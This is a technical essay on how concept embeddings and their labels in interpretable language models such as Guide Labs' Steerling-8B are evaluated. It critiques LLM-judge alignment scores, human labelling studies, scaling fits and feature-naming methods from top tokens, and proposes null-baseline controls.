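The labels come from Atlas, Guide Labs' annotation pipeline. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts. A language model named each concept. Guide Labs then trained the annotator that produced the passage labels.

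Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the risk this creates. Tags can end up in the same group because they share words rather than a meaning, and a language model may still give the group a fluent name. A second language model, given the same evidence, may then accept the name even if no person would recognise the concept.

The passage labels are also noisy. Guide Labs had the same Mistral model rate 4.93 million of the annotator's labels, again from 1 to 5, on text the annotator hadn't trained on. The average was 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present. A typical label therefore marks a passage that touches on the concept but isn't mainly about it. A vector trained on passages like these will probably pick up some vocabulary from neighbouring subjects, even if the label describes the concept well.

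### The human study

To find out whether people recognise the concepts, Guide Labs showed them words that are unusually common in each concept's passages. It calls these lifted words and ranks them by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is the word's frequency in the concept's passages and P(w) is its frequency overall. If "paperback" makes up one word in 2,000 in publishing passages and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 50. "The" is about equally common everywhere, so its lift is close to 1 and it drops out. Very rare words cause the opposite problem. If publishing passages make up a thousandth of the text, a typo that occurs once, in one of those passages, gets the maximum lift of 1,000. Guide Labs therefore sets a minimum frequency. It also reduces words to their dictionary forms, so "publishes" and "published" don't take separate places.

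In the first phase, nine annotators saw lists of lifted words for 100 concepts, without labels. Ten concepts came from each of the nine largest branches of a subject taxonomy, and ten came from the remaining branches combined. The annotators named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether its words formed a recognisable concept. This is harder than approving a supplied name, because annotators have to find the theme themselves.

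The 303 responses had an average coherence of 3.52. Annotators found a recognisable concept in 55% of them, rated 27% as borderline and judged 17% incoherent or noisy. Their agreement was moderate, with an intraclass correlation of 0.43 (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between concepts rather than between annotators). For 53% of the concepts, all the annotators agreed on whether the words were coherent.

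In the second phase, eight annotators saw the lifted words for a concept again, this time with five candidate names in random order, and rated how well each name fitted. The candidates were the Atlas label, two names that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors. One distractor was the label of a nearby concept in the taxonomy, and the other was a label whose text embedding was close to that of the right one. Annotators did not know where the names came from and did not rate names they had written. In eight cases, a generic filler replaced a missing human name.

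| Candidate name | Average fit (1 to 5) | Standard deviation | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas label | 3.98 | 1.04 | 205 |
| Name written by a person | 3.50 | 1.17 | 402 |
| Label with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 1.30 | 205 |
| Label nearby in the taxonomy | 2.08 | 1.11 | 205 |
| Generic filler | 1.62 | 1.06 | 8 |

Annotators gave the Atlas label a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for names written by people. In direct comparisons, the Atlas label beat a human name with a probability of 0.62. These results are good evidence that the labels describe something real in the text. They don't show that language models name things better than people, because the model worked from groups of tags while the annotators had only the list of words.

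Madsen and colleagues also report that the Atlas label's advantage was larger for coherent lists (about half a point) than for incoherent ones (0.22). They take this as a sign that the model was naming real structure rather than inventing plausible names. Another possible explanation is that no name fits an incoherent list, so all the scores are low and there is less room for a gap.

The 1,025 ratings cover only 34 concepts. All eight annotators rated 20 of these, which account for 160 of the 205 sets of ratings. The study is large enough to compare Atlas and human names, as its power analysis confirms, but people have checked the labels of only about 0.1% of the library.

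### Corpus words are not top tokens

The paper draws a further conclusion, that the study supports using an LLM judge as a scalable substitute for people when measuring alignment. This doesn't follow, because the study and the metric have only the labels in common:

| | Human study | Known Concept Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Words common in the concept's passages | Tokens that the concept embedding promotes |
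| Form of the evidence | Dictionary forms of whole words | Raw tokens, including fragments and punctuation |
| Rater | People | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B-Instruct |
| Names shown | Five, in random order | One, presented as correct |

Guide Labs can compute lifted words from the annotated text alone, so the words don't depend on Steerling-8B. When people agree that "academic and commercial publishing" fits such words, they confirm that the annotator put the label on suitable passages. The study has no data on whether the publishing vector points towards those words. The paper treats the two kinds of evidence as interchangeable when it describes the metric as applying to "lifted words or the tokens most boosted by a steering vector".

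The study also has no data on whether Mistral's ratings agree with people's, because Mistral didn't rate the lists that people rated. To validate Mistral directly, researchers could have people rate how well the top-token lists of a few hundred concepts match their labels, then compare those ratings with Mistral's for each concept. Stammbach and colleagues found agreement between ChatGPT and people, but that doesn't validate Mistral for this task, because ChatGPT rated the coherence of topic-model lists without a label.

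Guide Labs could also score the match without a judge by counting how many of a vector's top tokens are among the concept's lifted words. This would work for the pretrained checkpoint, but the result would be partly circular after mid-training, because one of the mid-training losses rewarded the model for producing tokens with high lift.

People gave the distractors, which were labels of other concepts with similar embeddings, an average score of 2.72, well above the minimum of 1. If Mistral rated them similarly, a model whose vectors all matched neighbouring concepts instead of their own would score about 2.7. That is slightly more than the 2.6 at which alignment stopped improving in Guide Labs' ablation when labels no longer replaced the model's own predictions. Guide Labs hasn't published Mistral's ratings for wrong labels, so it is unclear how far 2.6, or even 3.77, is above what mismatched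 pairs would get.

### Does alignment rise with scale?

Guide Labs reports that alignment improves as models grow and train for longer. The evidence comes from two families of models with concept modules, diffusion models like Steerling-8B and autoregressive models, which predict one token at a time from left to right. Guide Labs trained four to six sizes of each family at each of four compute budgets, from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The paper says its models cover three orders of magnitude of compute, but the largest of these four budgets is only about 31 times the smallest. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times the largest budget.

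For each family, the researchers fitted the curve

m(C) = e − A · C^(−β)

where m is the alignment score, C is compute, and e is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. A and β determine how large the gap to the ceiling is and how fast it closes. The August 2026 version of the paper adds a second fit, which separates the number of parameters P from the number of training tokens D:

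m(P, D) = e − (A_P · P^(−α) + A_D · D^(−β))

In the table, R² is the share of the variation between models that each fit accounts for. The predictions for Steerling-8B use only the smaller models.

| Family | Fit | Ceiling (90% interval) | R² | Predicted at 8B | Measured at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Compute | 3.92 (3.79 to 5.00) | 0.64 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Diffusion | Parameters and tokens | 5.00 (3.88 to 5.00) | 0.93 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
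| Autoregressive | Compute | 5.00 (3.81 to 5.00) | 0.56 | 4.20 | No model |
| Autoregressive | Parameters and tokens | 4.64 (4.28 to 5.00) | 0.93 | None given | No model |

In the June version of their paper, Madsen and colleagues wrote that alignment "rises toward saturating at the judge ceiling", meaning the maximum rating of 5. Only the compute fits existed then, and the claim matched only the autoregressive fit, which has no 8B model to test it. The diffusion curve levelled off more than a point below the maximum. The August version keeps the sentence, but in the new fits the diffusion ceiling is 5.00 and the autoregressive ceiling is lower. Adding one variable to the formula moved the diffusion ceiling by more than a point, so the data don't determine where it is. All four intervals extend to 5.00, and the authors advise reading a ceiling at the limit of the scale as a bound, not an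 estimate.

A ceiling of 5 would also be surprising given the human study. Suppose 17% of concepts had evidence too noisy for any vector to score above 2, in line with the share of responses annotators judged incoherent. The average would then be about 4.5 even if every other concept scored 5.

Several results suggest that alignment in the diffusion family had already flattened by the scale of Steerling-8B. Among the small diffusion models, the score rose by about 0.45 for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, Steerling-8B would have scored roughly 4.6. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the substitution ablation reached about 3.7 after some 30 billion tokens, and Steerling-8B scored less than 0.1 higher with more than five times the parameters and 45 times the tokens. Steerling-8B's early peak near 4 is weak evidence of the same flattening.

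This makes the forecast of 3.87 less impressive, because guessing that Steerling-8B would match the 1.5-billion-parameter model would have been more accurate. The curve still did much better than a straight line would have, and its error of 0.1 is small compared with the range of the smaller models' scores, about 2.6 to 3.8.

The autoregressive family may have more room to improve, but its scores rise slowly with compute. Its compute fit has an exponent of 0.099, so ten times as much compute closes about a fifth of the gap to the ceiling. According to the curve, an autoregressive model with Steerling-8B's compute would score 4.20. Reaching 4.5 would take about 115 times as much compute, even if the ceiling is 5.

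### Training tokens and model size

Treating parameter count and training tokens as separate variables explains much more of the variation among the small models. For the same training compute, a smaller model trained on more text tends to have better alignment than a larger model trained on less. Guide Labs summarises this as "data buys human alignment". Detecting concepts in text and keeping the known and discovered parts separate depend more on model size, so no single split between parameters and tokens is best for all three.

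The amount of training data could matter because each concept embedding has to learn from its own passages. If a concept occurs in one chunk in 100,000, and a chunk has 150 tokens, a billion-token run contains only about 67 chunks with that concept. A run of 1.35 trillion tokens contains about 90,000. A rare concept's vector might hardly move from its random starting point in the shorter run, while a common concept would get enough examples in either. Average alignment would then rise as more rare concepts got enough examples, and flatten once most of them had. Guide Labs could test this by reporting alignment separately for common and rare concepts.

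The second fit predicts the small diffusion models better than the simpler compute curve does, but it missed Steerling-8B by about 0.2, twice the compute curve's error. It has five free parameters and was fitted to a few dozen models at most, so it may have overfitted. Steerling-8B was also trained somewhat differently from the small models, with a different masking schedule and less dropout on the residual, and neither curve accounts for these differences.

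Its ceiling of 5.00 for diffusion models is also misleading. The exponent on parameters in that fit is 0.022, so a model ten times as large reduces the parameter term by only 5%. Halving the term would take tens of trillions of times as many parameters. The term therefore acts almost like a fixed deduction, and a diffusion model of any realistic size would level off below 5.00 however much text it was trained on.

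Alignment hardly changed during annealing, the last fifth of each small run, when the learning rate falls to zero. Its slope against compute was 0.447 before annealing and 0.449 after (the paper's text gives 0.437 for the value after annealing). The measured dependence between the known and discovered parts fell during annealing to between a third and a tenth of its earlier value.

Madsen and colleagues explain that alignment depends only on the concept embeddings and the output projection, not on how the module mixes its parts when it runs. Switching from labels to predictions therefore doesn't itself affect alignment. Annealing also continues to train the weights, which could have moved the embeddings, but the stable score suggests that they didn't move enough to change their top tokens much. Alignment measured on an unfinished model should therefore be a fair guide to the finished one,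 at least over this last stretch of training.

### What an average of 3.77 can hide

An average of 3.77 could come from a library where nearly every concept is decent or from one where a large minority have failed:

| Rating | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 59% |
| 4 | 77% | 0% |
| 3 | 23% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 41% |
| Average | 3.77 | 3.77 |

In library B, 41% of concepts have a rating of 2 or less, the largest share possible with this average. In a library of 33,732 concepts, almost 14,000 vectors would have mostly unrelated tokens. An auditor who looks up one concept would want to know which library it came from, because the label is a reasonable guide to any list in library A but either very good or nearly useless in library B.

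The share of concepts at each rating would settle this. Guide Labs already published histograms like this in February 2026 for several other measures of concept quality, including language-model ratings of how crisp and how useful each concept is. A breakdown by rating would also show whether the rise with scale came from improvements in good lists or in failed ones.

The average also depends on which concepts are in the library. About 33,606 of the known concepts are subjects of texts, and 38% of the library falls under science. Only about 80 concepts describe tone, 38 concern references to demographic groups, and eight belong to a category that the paper calls "alignment-relevant" (the word has a different meaning in the name of the score). A random sample of 500 concepts would contain about one tone concept and usually none of the eight. Scientific subjects tend to have distinctive vocabularies,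 which should make them easier to match with tokens than formal tone, for example. The score of 3.77 therefore mostly reflects matches for subject matter and provides almost no evidence about the smaller groups, even though an auditor may care more about references to demographic groups than about branches of geometry. Guide Labs would have to score each group separately, and could easily rate all 126 concepts in the three small groups.

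### A judge that already has the label

The judge reads the label before the tokens, and its instructions are to count loosely related terms, so a connection is easy to find. Given the label "Risk and Danger", a reader can justify "bridge", "market", "night" or "dog". Hingmire and colleagues found that people stretch a theme to fit stray words. A judge that is given a label already has a theme, so the same habit could raise its ratings.

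Word fragments make false matches hard to avoid. Knowing the label helps a judge recognise "prin" and "cess" as parts of "princess" rather than noise. But a two-letter fragment can begin many words, and a judge that knows the label can usually find one that fits. Instructing the judge to accept parts of words therefore reduces missed matches but makes false ones more likely.

One alternative is to have the judge name the list first and then compare that name with the label, as Guide Labs' annotators did with lifted words in the first phase of the human study. Another is a matching task, such as the game Guide Labs has published, in which the player pairs five concept labels with five shuffled token lists. Because every label is available for every list, the player can't just look for a way to make one label fit. Random guessing gets one pair right on average and has a 1 in 120 chance of getting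 all five right.

The game is a demonstration, and the company reports no results from it. It is also easy, because labels such as "SQL Query Keywords" and "Wide-Angle Photography" share almost no vocabulary. A player could succeed even if each vector captured only its general field. A harder version would offer five labels from the same part of the taxonomy, and the candidate names from the second phase of the human study would work well. If people or a judge rated the same labels and distractors against top tokens instead of lifted words, the results would show whether the vectors separate a concept from its neighbours as clearly as the text does.

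The choice of judge adds another uncertainty, because Guide Labs uses the same Mistral model to rate the annotator's labels, the token lists and the text that Steerling-8B writes under steering. If Mistral rates scientific terms too highly, for example, all three measures will be too high for scientific concepts, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A second judge from another developer would help reveal such a bias. Its average might differ from 3.77 simply because it uses the scale differently, so it would be more informative to check whether both judges rate the same concepts lowest.

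Most of what an outside team would need to replicate the test is public. The paper includes the prompt, anyone can download the judge, and Classmethod's trial of Steerling-8B showed that outsiders can multiply the known concept embeddings by the output projection. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a replication, and no post title on the Guide Labs blog announces one or a revised metric. A replicator would have to choose k and n, and could reproduce the 3.77 figure exactly only by guessing the company's choices. Scoring the same lists at several values of k would avoid the guesswork and show how much the result depends on list length.

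## Naming unlabelled concepts from their tokens

A discovered concept or an SAE feature has no label to compare with its tokens, so someone has to read the tokens and propose one. A name based on those tokens will nearly always fit them, so testing whether it also fits the vector requires evidence that wasn't used to choose the name.

One vector in GPT-2, for example, has "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" among its top tokens. "Burgers" and "sushi" count against the name "drinks", but the list isn't enough to choose between "food and drink", "things on a menu" and "an evening out". Texts on which the vector is active might help, and so might the text the model writes when someone amplifies it.

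An easier check is to hide part of the list. One reader names the concept from half of the top tokens, and another uses that name to pick the remaining tokens out of a set that includes decoys. This would catch a name based on only two or three striking words. But both halves come from the same vector and projection, so success would show only that the whole list shares a theme.

### What people could name

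The GPT-2 list comes from a study of vectors that nobody had trained to stand for anything. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked at the feed-forward network in each layer of a language model, which adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the hidden state:

FFN(x) = Σ m_i v_i

The weights m_i depend on the input text, but the vectors v_i, which the paper calls value vectors, don't change after training. W can therefore rank tokens for each v_i without any input text, just as it does for a concept embedding.

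The researchers sampled ten value vectors from every layer of two models, for a total of 120 vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM, a 16-layer model with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. Graduate students in language processing looked at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector and searched for patterns shared by at least four of them. They described each pattern and classified it as semantic (such as mammals) or syntactic (such as past-tense verbs), with a further class for names in WikiLM. For comparison, the researchers included ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones.

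The table gives the share of top tokens that annotators assigned to some pattern:

| Vectors | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Complete feed-forward outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Complete outputs, not counting stop words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

These are shares of tokens, not of vectors. In an average GPT-2 list, about 11 of the 30 tokens belonged to a pattern. Annotators found 1.1 patterns per value vector in GPT-2 and 1.5 in WikiLM, compared with about 0.5 per random vector. Four tokens are enough for a pattern, so a vector can count as having a concept even if the other 26 tokens in its list fit no pattern.

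People readily find patterns in the token lists of random vectors, which have none by design. In WikiLM, all of these patterns consisted of names, reflecting the large share of names in that model's vocabulary. Semantic patterns better distinguish value vectors from random ones. In GPT-2, they covered 24.9% of the tokens for value vectors and only 4% for random vectors. This is good evidence that many value vectors give high scores to groups of related words, although ten random lists are a small sample and the paper reports no check on whether two annotators would find the same patterns.

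The raw share of tokens that annotators group can mislead. In GPT-2, annotators grouped more tokens for the complete outputs, which are sums of thousands of value vectors, than for single value vectors, but about three quarters of the grouped tokens were stop words or punctuation. Such lists were easy to name, but the names had little use.

The paper's worked example, a vector from WikiLM, shows how much judgement the task requires. The annotator put 24 of its 30 words under positions and directions, including "front", "aft" and "north". Three more ("Name", "name" and "surname") went under naming, although the instructions set a minimum of four words per pattern. The annotator assigned no pattern to "etymology", which could have been the fourth. The annotator also left out "hind", which would fit with "rear" and "aft". The annotators for WikiLM had a short automatic definition beside each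 word, and the one for "hind" described a fish.

Geva and colleagues think their figures underestimate the number of concepts, because the lists contain rare words, homonyms and fragments, and because some patterns require specialist knowledge. That is plausible, but annotators can also find patterns where none exist, as they did with the random lists. The study's only test of individual names against other evidence was an experiment that steered GPT-2 with ten vectors chosen for words such as "safe" and "thank".

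Annotating each vector took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate, the 101,196 discovered concepts in Steerling-8B would take about 14,300 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work, so naming concepts on that scale requires a language model.

### Names from tokens and names from texts

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had GPT-4o mini write descriptions from three kinds of material:

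| Method | Material for the description |
|---|---|
| MaxAct | Texts on which the feature is most active |
| VocabProj | The 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens after normalising the feature's vector and multiplying it by W |
| TokenChange | The 20 tokens at each end of the ranking by how much their logits change when the feature is amplified |

For TokenChange, the researchers ran the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the feature held at a high value. They averaged the change in each token's logit over all positions. Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes the effect of later layers processing the vector. Both methods take little compute, whereas MaxAct requires running the model over a large body of text to find where each feature is active.

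The study covered 12,160 features. Most were SAE features from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and the rest were neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. The study tested each description in two ways.

In the input test, another language model read only the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. In the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and a judge then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

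MaxAct did better on the input test, and the two token-based methods did better on the output test, often by up to 15% to 30%. This is partly because each method resembles the test it did better on. MaxAct descriptions come from texts that activate the feature, which is what the input test checks. TokenChange finds its tokens by amplifying the feature, and the output test produces its texts the same way, though from other prompts. VocabProj resembles the output test somewhat less, but steering with a vector near the end of the network tends to put that vector's top tokens directly into the text.

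The input test is therefore the more independent check on a name that comes from tokens. For SAE features of Gemma-2's hidden states, descriptions that combined VocabProj and TokenChange scored only 3.5 points below MaxAct, so the promoted tokens indicated what activates those features almost as well as the activating texts did. The gap was much larger in other cases, so a small gap can't be assumed for a new model.

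Descriptions from activating texts, the standard method, were generally worse at identifying a feature's effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite 2024 work by Paulo and colleagues that found negative correlations between several input-based scores and a score based on intervening in the model. A name that fits the texts that activate a feature therefore needs a separate test of whether it describes the feature's effect, and vice versa.

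Many features remain unexplained even at the best output-test scores, which were about 66% for SAE features of hidden states and 45% to 50% for features in feed-forward layers. If the judge recognised some features and guessed at random on the others, these scores imply that it recognised about half of the hidden-state features and between a sixth and a quarter of the feed-forward ones. VocabProj also did worse in early layers, as the logit lens does.

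### What combining the methods adds

Descriptions that used all three methods consistently beat those from any single method, with one exception. For Gemma-2, the gain over the next best method was 6% to 10% on both tests. The exception was for the Llama neurons, where a more elaborate version of MaxAct had the highest score on the input test. This version generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activity.

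The researchers combined the methods in two ways. Giving GPT-4o mini all the raw material at once generally worked better on the input test, while joining the three finished descriptions worked best on the output test. Asking a language model to condense the descriptions into one summary gave worse results. A short name may not have room for both what activates a feature and what it promotes.

One feature in the paper is active mainly in text about business and financial competition, and it promotes words about war. This combination suggests phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The name "war" would describe the tokens accurately, but an auditor who relied on it would expect the feature to be active in text about military history.

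The researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions for 100 Gemma-2 features by hand. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the tokens suggested a broader concept than the texts. The remaining 13% had no clear relation.

The comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, yet some pairs were unrelated. MaxAct described one feature as mentions of notable locations, organisations or events, while VocabProj described it as self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show that a description is the right name. The tests are lenient enough to allow this. One strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass the input test, and the output test compares the feature with only two random ones. For a book-related feature,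 "libraries", "paperbacks" and "academic publishing" would all pass the output test if the random features were about weather and source code. A stricter version would choose the two competing features from those with the most similar token lists.

Language models also add some variation to the names. Feldhus and Kopf warn that descriptions depend heavily on the prompt and on the model that writes them, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that their token-based methods are also sensitive to the prompt. Repeating the naming step with another model would show which names are stable, although two models could produce the same wrong name.

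### Predicting inputs for dead features

Names from tokens can also be tested on features with no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features of Gemma-2 that a public database listed as "dead", meaning they had never been active on the database's texts. For each feature, they had a language model write 150 sentences from the token-based descriptions. They also built 1,450 short sequences by combining the tokens.

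Of the features from hidden states, 62% activated on at least one of these inputs, compared with only 9.1% of those from feed-forward layers. This result is useful because any information a token list gives about a feature's inputs can't have come from activating texts. However, it is stronger evidence for the tokens than for the names. Of the revived features, 73% activated on an input consisting of a start marker and one listed token, but only 12% activated on a sentence written from a description.

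A single token after a start marker is also an unusual input, and some features may respond to many such inputs regardless of the token. The revival rate is therefore evidence for a feature's own list only to the extent that it exceeds the rate for tokens from other features' lists.

Some features can't be named well from their tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of features that track a position in the text, which no word in the vocabulary expresses. The texts that activate such features are a better starting point for naming them.

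### Checking words against images

With models that describe images, a researcher can also compare a concept's words with the pictures that activate it. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues did this in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024), using DePALM, a captioning model that connects an image encoder to a frozen language model, OPT-6.7B.

They learned a separate set of concepts for each of several common words. For "dog", they collected images for which both the model's caption and a reference caption contained the word, and recorded the model's hidden state at that word in layer 31 of 32. They put these states in the columns of a matrix Z and looked for matrices U and V that minimise

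‖Z − UV‖² + λ‖V‖₁

The 20 columns of U are the concept vectors, and the entries of V measure how strongly each image activates each concept. These entries can't be negative, and the second term keeps most of them small or zero. The objective doesn't include W or any other word.

To interpret a concept, the researchers multiplied its vector by W and took the top 15 tokens, then removed stop words, very short tokens and non-English tokens. The resulting lists for "dog" distinguished black dogs from brown ones, puppies from long-haired dogs, and the animal from hot dogs.

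In the main test, the researchers found the most active concept for each new image, then scored how well the concept's words matched the image. They used CLIPScore, which compares text and images in a shared embedding space. The "simple" baseline in the table uses the hidden states with the largest norms as concept vectors instead of learning any. Overlap is the average share of a concept's words that also appear in another concept's list.

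| Word | Random words | Simple baseline | Learned concepts | Reference captions | Overlap, simple | Overlap, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.519 | 0.546 | 0.610 | 0.783 | 0.371 | 0.086 |
| Bus | 0.507 | 0.667 | 0.634 | 0.736 | 0.622 | 0.177 |
| Train | 0.496 | 0.642 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.619 | 0.107 |
| Cat | 0.539 | 0.589 | 0.627 | 0.798 | 0.452 | 0.146 |

The learned concepts scored about a third of the way from the random words to the reference captions for "dog" and "cat", 55% of the way for "bus" and 65% for "train". The random words went through the same filter as the concept words, so the filter doesn't explain why the concept words scored higher. As another baseline, the researchers learned concepts from images of pure noise, and the resulting words scored even lower than the random ones.

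CLIPScore may favour DePALM somewhat, because DePALM's image encoder is a CLIP model. Comparing with the text of the reference captions avoids that problem, and the learned concepts also score clearly higher than the random words in that comparison for all four objects.

These tests give stronger evidence that the words fit the object than that they fit the particular concept. Every test image for "dog" contains a dog, so any list of dog words should beat random words. The simple baseline does well on "bus" even though more than 60% of the words in an average list also occur in another, which suggests that general bus words are enough for a good score. The learned concepts' lists overlap much less, so they can't all be repeating the same words. Scoring each group of images against the words of every other "dog" concept would show whether the lists fit their particular concepts, for example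 whether the list for brown dogs matches brown dogs better than the list for puppies does.

The choice of layer matters here too. Parekh and colleagues repeated the comparison between words and activating images at every layer for "dog" and "cat". In early layers, the words matched the images no better than random words did, and the match improved noticeably between layers 20 and 25.

### Discovered concepts in Steerling-8B

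Steerling-8B's discovered concepts come immediately before W, so they avoid the problem of early layers. In February 2026, Guide Labs named the discovered concepts from their top tokens and compared them with the known concepts on several scores. Its examples include a concept for "you" in six languages and another for typing errors.

An automatic score that Guide Labs calls analytical coherence combines separation, concentration and coherence, all computed from the model's representations. Known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45, and discovered concepts between 0.20 and 0.30, though the groups overlapped considerably. A language model also rated each concept from 0 to 10 for crispness and usefulness. In both groups, crispness ratings clustered around 7 to 8 and usefulness ratings peaked around 5 to 7.

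Guide Labs concludes that the discovered concepts are "not filler". It describes them as less coherent analytically but perhaps similarly crisp and useful, and suggests that their lower automatic score may reflect the lack of curated supervision rather than a basic difference in quality. But the two kinds of score measure different things, and the agreement on crispness is weaker evidence than it appears.

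The automatic score is a harmonic mean:

H = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component. If a concept scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three measures, H is 0.24, although the ordinary average is 0.57. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts H to 0.40. The whole gap between discovered and known concepts could therefore come from a small difference on one measure or a moderate difference on all three. Separate histograms for the three measures would show which explanation is right, but the published histogram shows only the combined score.

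The crispness ratings have a different problem. The judge saw each concept's top tokens and its label, but the labels for discovered concepts were written from those same tokens, so the judge was in effect checking a name against the list it came from. The test is harder for known concepts, because their labels existed before training and their vectors may have ended up pointing elsewhere. If the top tokens for "academic publishing" were about gardening, the mismatch would lower the rating, whereas a discovered concept with those tokens would be labelled "gardening" in the first place. Equal ratings for known and discovered concepts therefore don't show that the two are of equal quality.

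The ratings also vary little, with nearly every concept getting a 7 or an 8. The judge may be unable to tell good lists from mediocre ones, or it may give high ratings to any list with a fluent name. Ratings for named lists from random vectors would help to distinguish these possibilities.

None of these scores tests a name on new evidence. Such a test would be fairly easy in Steerling-8B because the model computes an activation for every discovered concept at every position. For a concept named "British spelling", someone could collect the passages where it is most active and ask a judge to choose between that name and the names of similar concepts, without showing the judge the token list. The token list would look the same whether the concept is active throughout British news articles or only just before a word whose spelling differs between countries.

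### A shared subspace

The way Guide Labs stores the discovered embeddings complicates the comparison further. The factorisation U = AB gives each concept its own row of r numbers in A, while all the concepts share the r rows of B. The embedding of concept j is therefore

U_j = Σ_s A_js B_s

Guide Labs introduced low-rank factorization of the embeddings to save parameters. With a rank of 256, for example, the 101,196 discovered embeddings would need about 27 million parameters instead of 414 million. But every embedding would then lie in the same 256-dimensional subspace of the model's 4,096 dimensions.

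The token scores have the same restriction. Multiplying by W gives

W U_j = Σ_s A_js (W B_s)

so each discovered concept's scores are a mixture of the same r score lists, one for each row of B. This doesn't limit the model to r concepts, because different mixtures can put very different tokens at the top. It does mean that the lists aren't independent of each other. If a stray token scores highly in a part of B that many concepts use, it can turn up in many of their lists.

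The subspace is also crowded. At rank 256, it would hold about 395 discovered concepts per dimension, compared with about eight known concepts per dimension in the full space. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.06 in magnitude, four times the value in 4,096 dimensions. If separation measures how far a concept is from its neighbours, as its name suggests, discovered concepts would tend to score lower even if their tokens were just as meaningful.

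The same restriction affects Guide Labs' map of the embeddings, which compresses them into two dimensions and shows known and discovered concepts in distinct but adjacent regions. The two groups do differ in structure, which Guide Labs takes the map to confirm, but the storage format could separate them on the map without any difference in what they represent. A random vector in the full space has only a sixteenth of its squared length inside a 256-dimensional subspace. The independence loss could also contribute to the separation.

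The storage format had no effect on Known Concept Alignment, but that doesn't settle this because the score covers only known concepts. A more direct test would project the known embeddings onto the subspace that B spans and recalculate their analytical coherence. If their scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.30, the storage format could account for the gap, and the lower scores would be no reason to distrust the discovered concepts' names.

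## Controls for token lists that look meaningful by chance

A vector that represents no concept can still produce a token list with a theme, because related tokens tend to have similar rows in the output projection W. For a random direction, the correlation between two tokens' scores equals the cosine between their rows. Suppose that all rows have the same length and that "Penguin" gets the highest score in Steerling-8B's vocabulary, about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. A token whose row has a cosine of 0.5 with the "Penguin" row then has an expected score 2.2 standard deviations above the mean and about a 4% chance of reaching the top ten, compared with 0.01% for an unrelated token. If "Penguin" has 50 such neighbours, about two of them will also reach the top ten on average, and a reader may mistake the three related words for evidence of a concept.

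A coherence score or an alignment rating therefore needs a null baseline, which is the score that meaningless vectors or wrong labels get under the same procedure. Several controls can provide one, and each tests a different explanation for a good score:

| Control | What a high score for the control would mean |
|---|---|
| Random directions | W supplies the themes by itself |
| Rows of single tokens | A vector for one word is enough for a good list |
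| Averages of unrelated rows | The rater overlooks mixed themes |
| Labels shuffled among concepts | The rater accepts almost any label |
| Labels of close neighbours | The lists fit a general field, not a particular concept |
| An untrained model | The score comes from the rater or the tokeniser |
| A trained model without the concept losses | Ordinary text prediction already produces the alignment |

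### Random directions and token rows

Changing a vector's length doesn't change the order of its tokens, so a random vector needs to match the real vectors in length only if the test uses the scores themselves. Matching their covariance matters more, because the concept embeddings in a model may share certain directions, such as one that favours common words, and vectors drawn evenly from all directions would lack this shared part.

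A simple way to make matched vectors is to mix the real ones. Subtract the average embedding K̄ from each of the n concept embeddings, multiply each result by an independent random number g_i from a standard bell curve, and add everything up:

r = K̄ + (1/√n) Σ g_i (K_i − K̄)

The resulting vectors have the same mean and covariance as the real embeddings, but each one mixes thousands of concepts. For Steerling-8B's discovered concepts, this method keeps the random vectors inside the 256-dimensional subspace that the real embeddings share. Geva and colleagues matched only the mean and standard deviation, and their annotators still grouped 16% of the tokens for random vectors in GPT-2.

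A single token's row is a harder control for coherence. If we use the row for "Penguin" as the vector, the list will contain that token's neighbours and will probably look coherent. A concept embedding that scores no better may represent only one word. We can also test the rater with the average of the rows for "Penguin", "gravel" and "Tuesday". Its list should mix three small groups, so a rater who gives it 4 out of 5 isn't judging whether the tokens share one meaning.

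### Shuffling the labels

To test whether lists match their labels, we can shuffle the labels among the lists. A generous judge, a vague label or a stray token that appears on many lists will affect the true and shuffled pairings equally.

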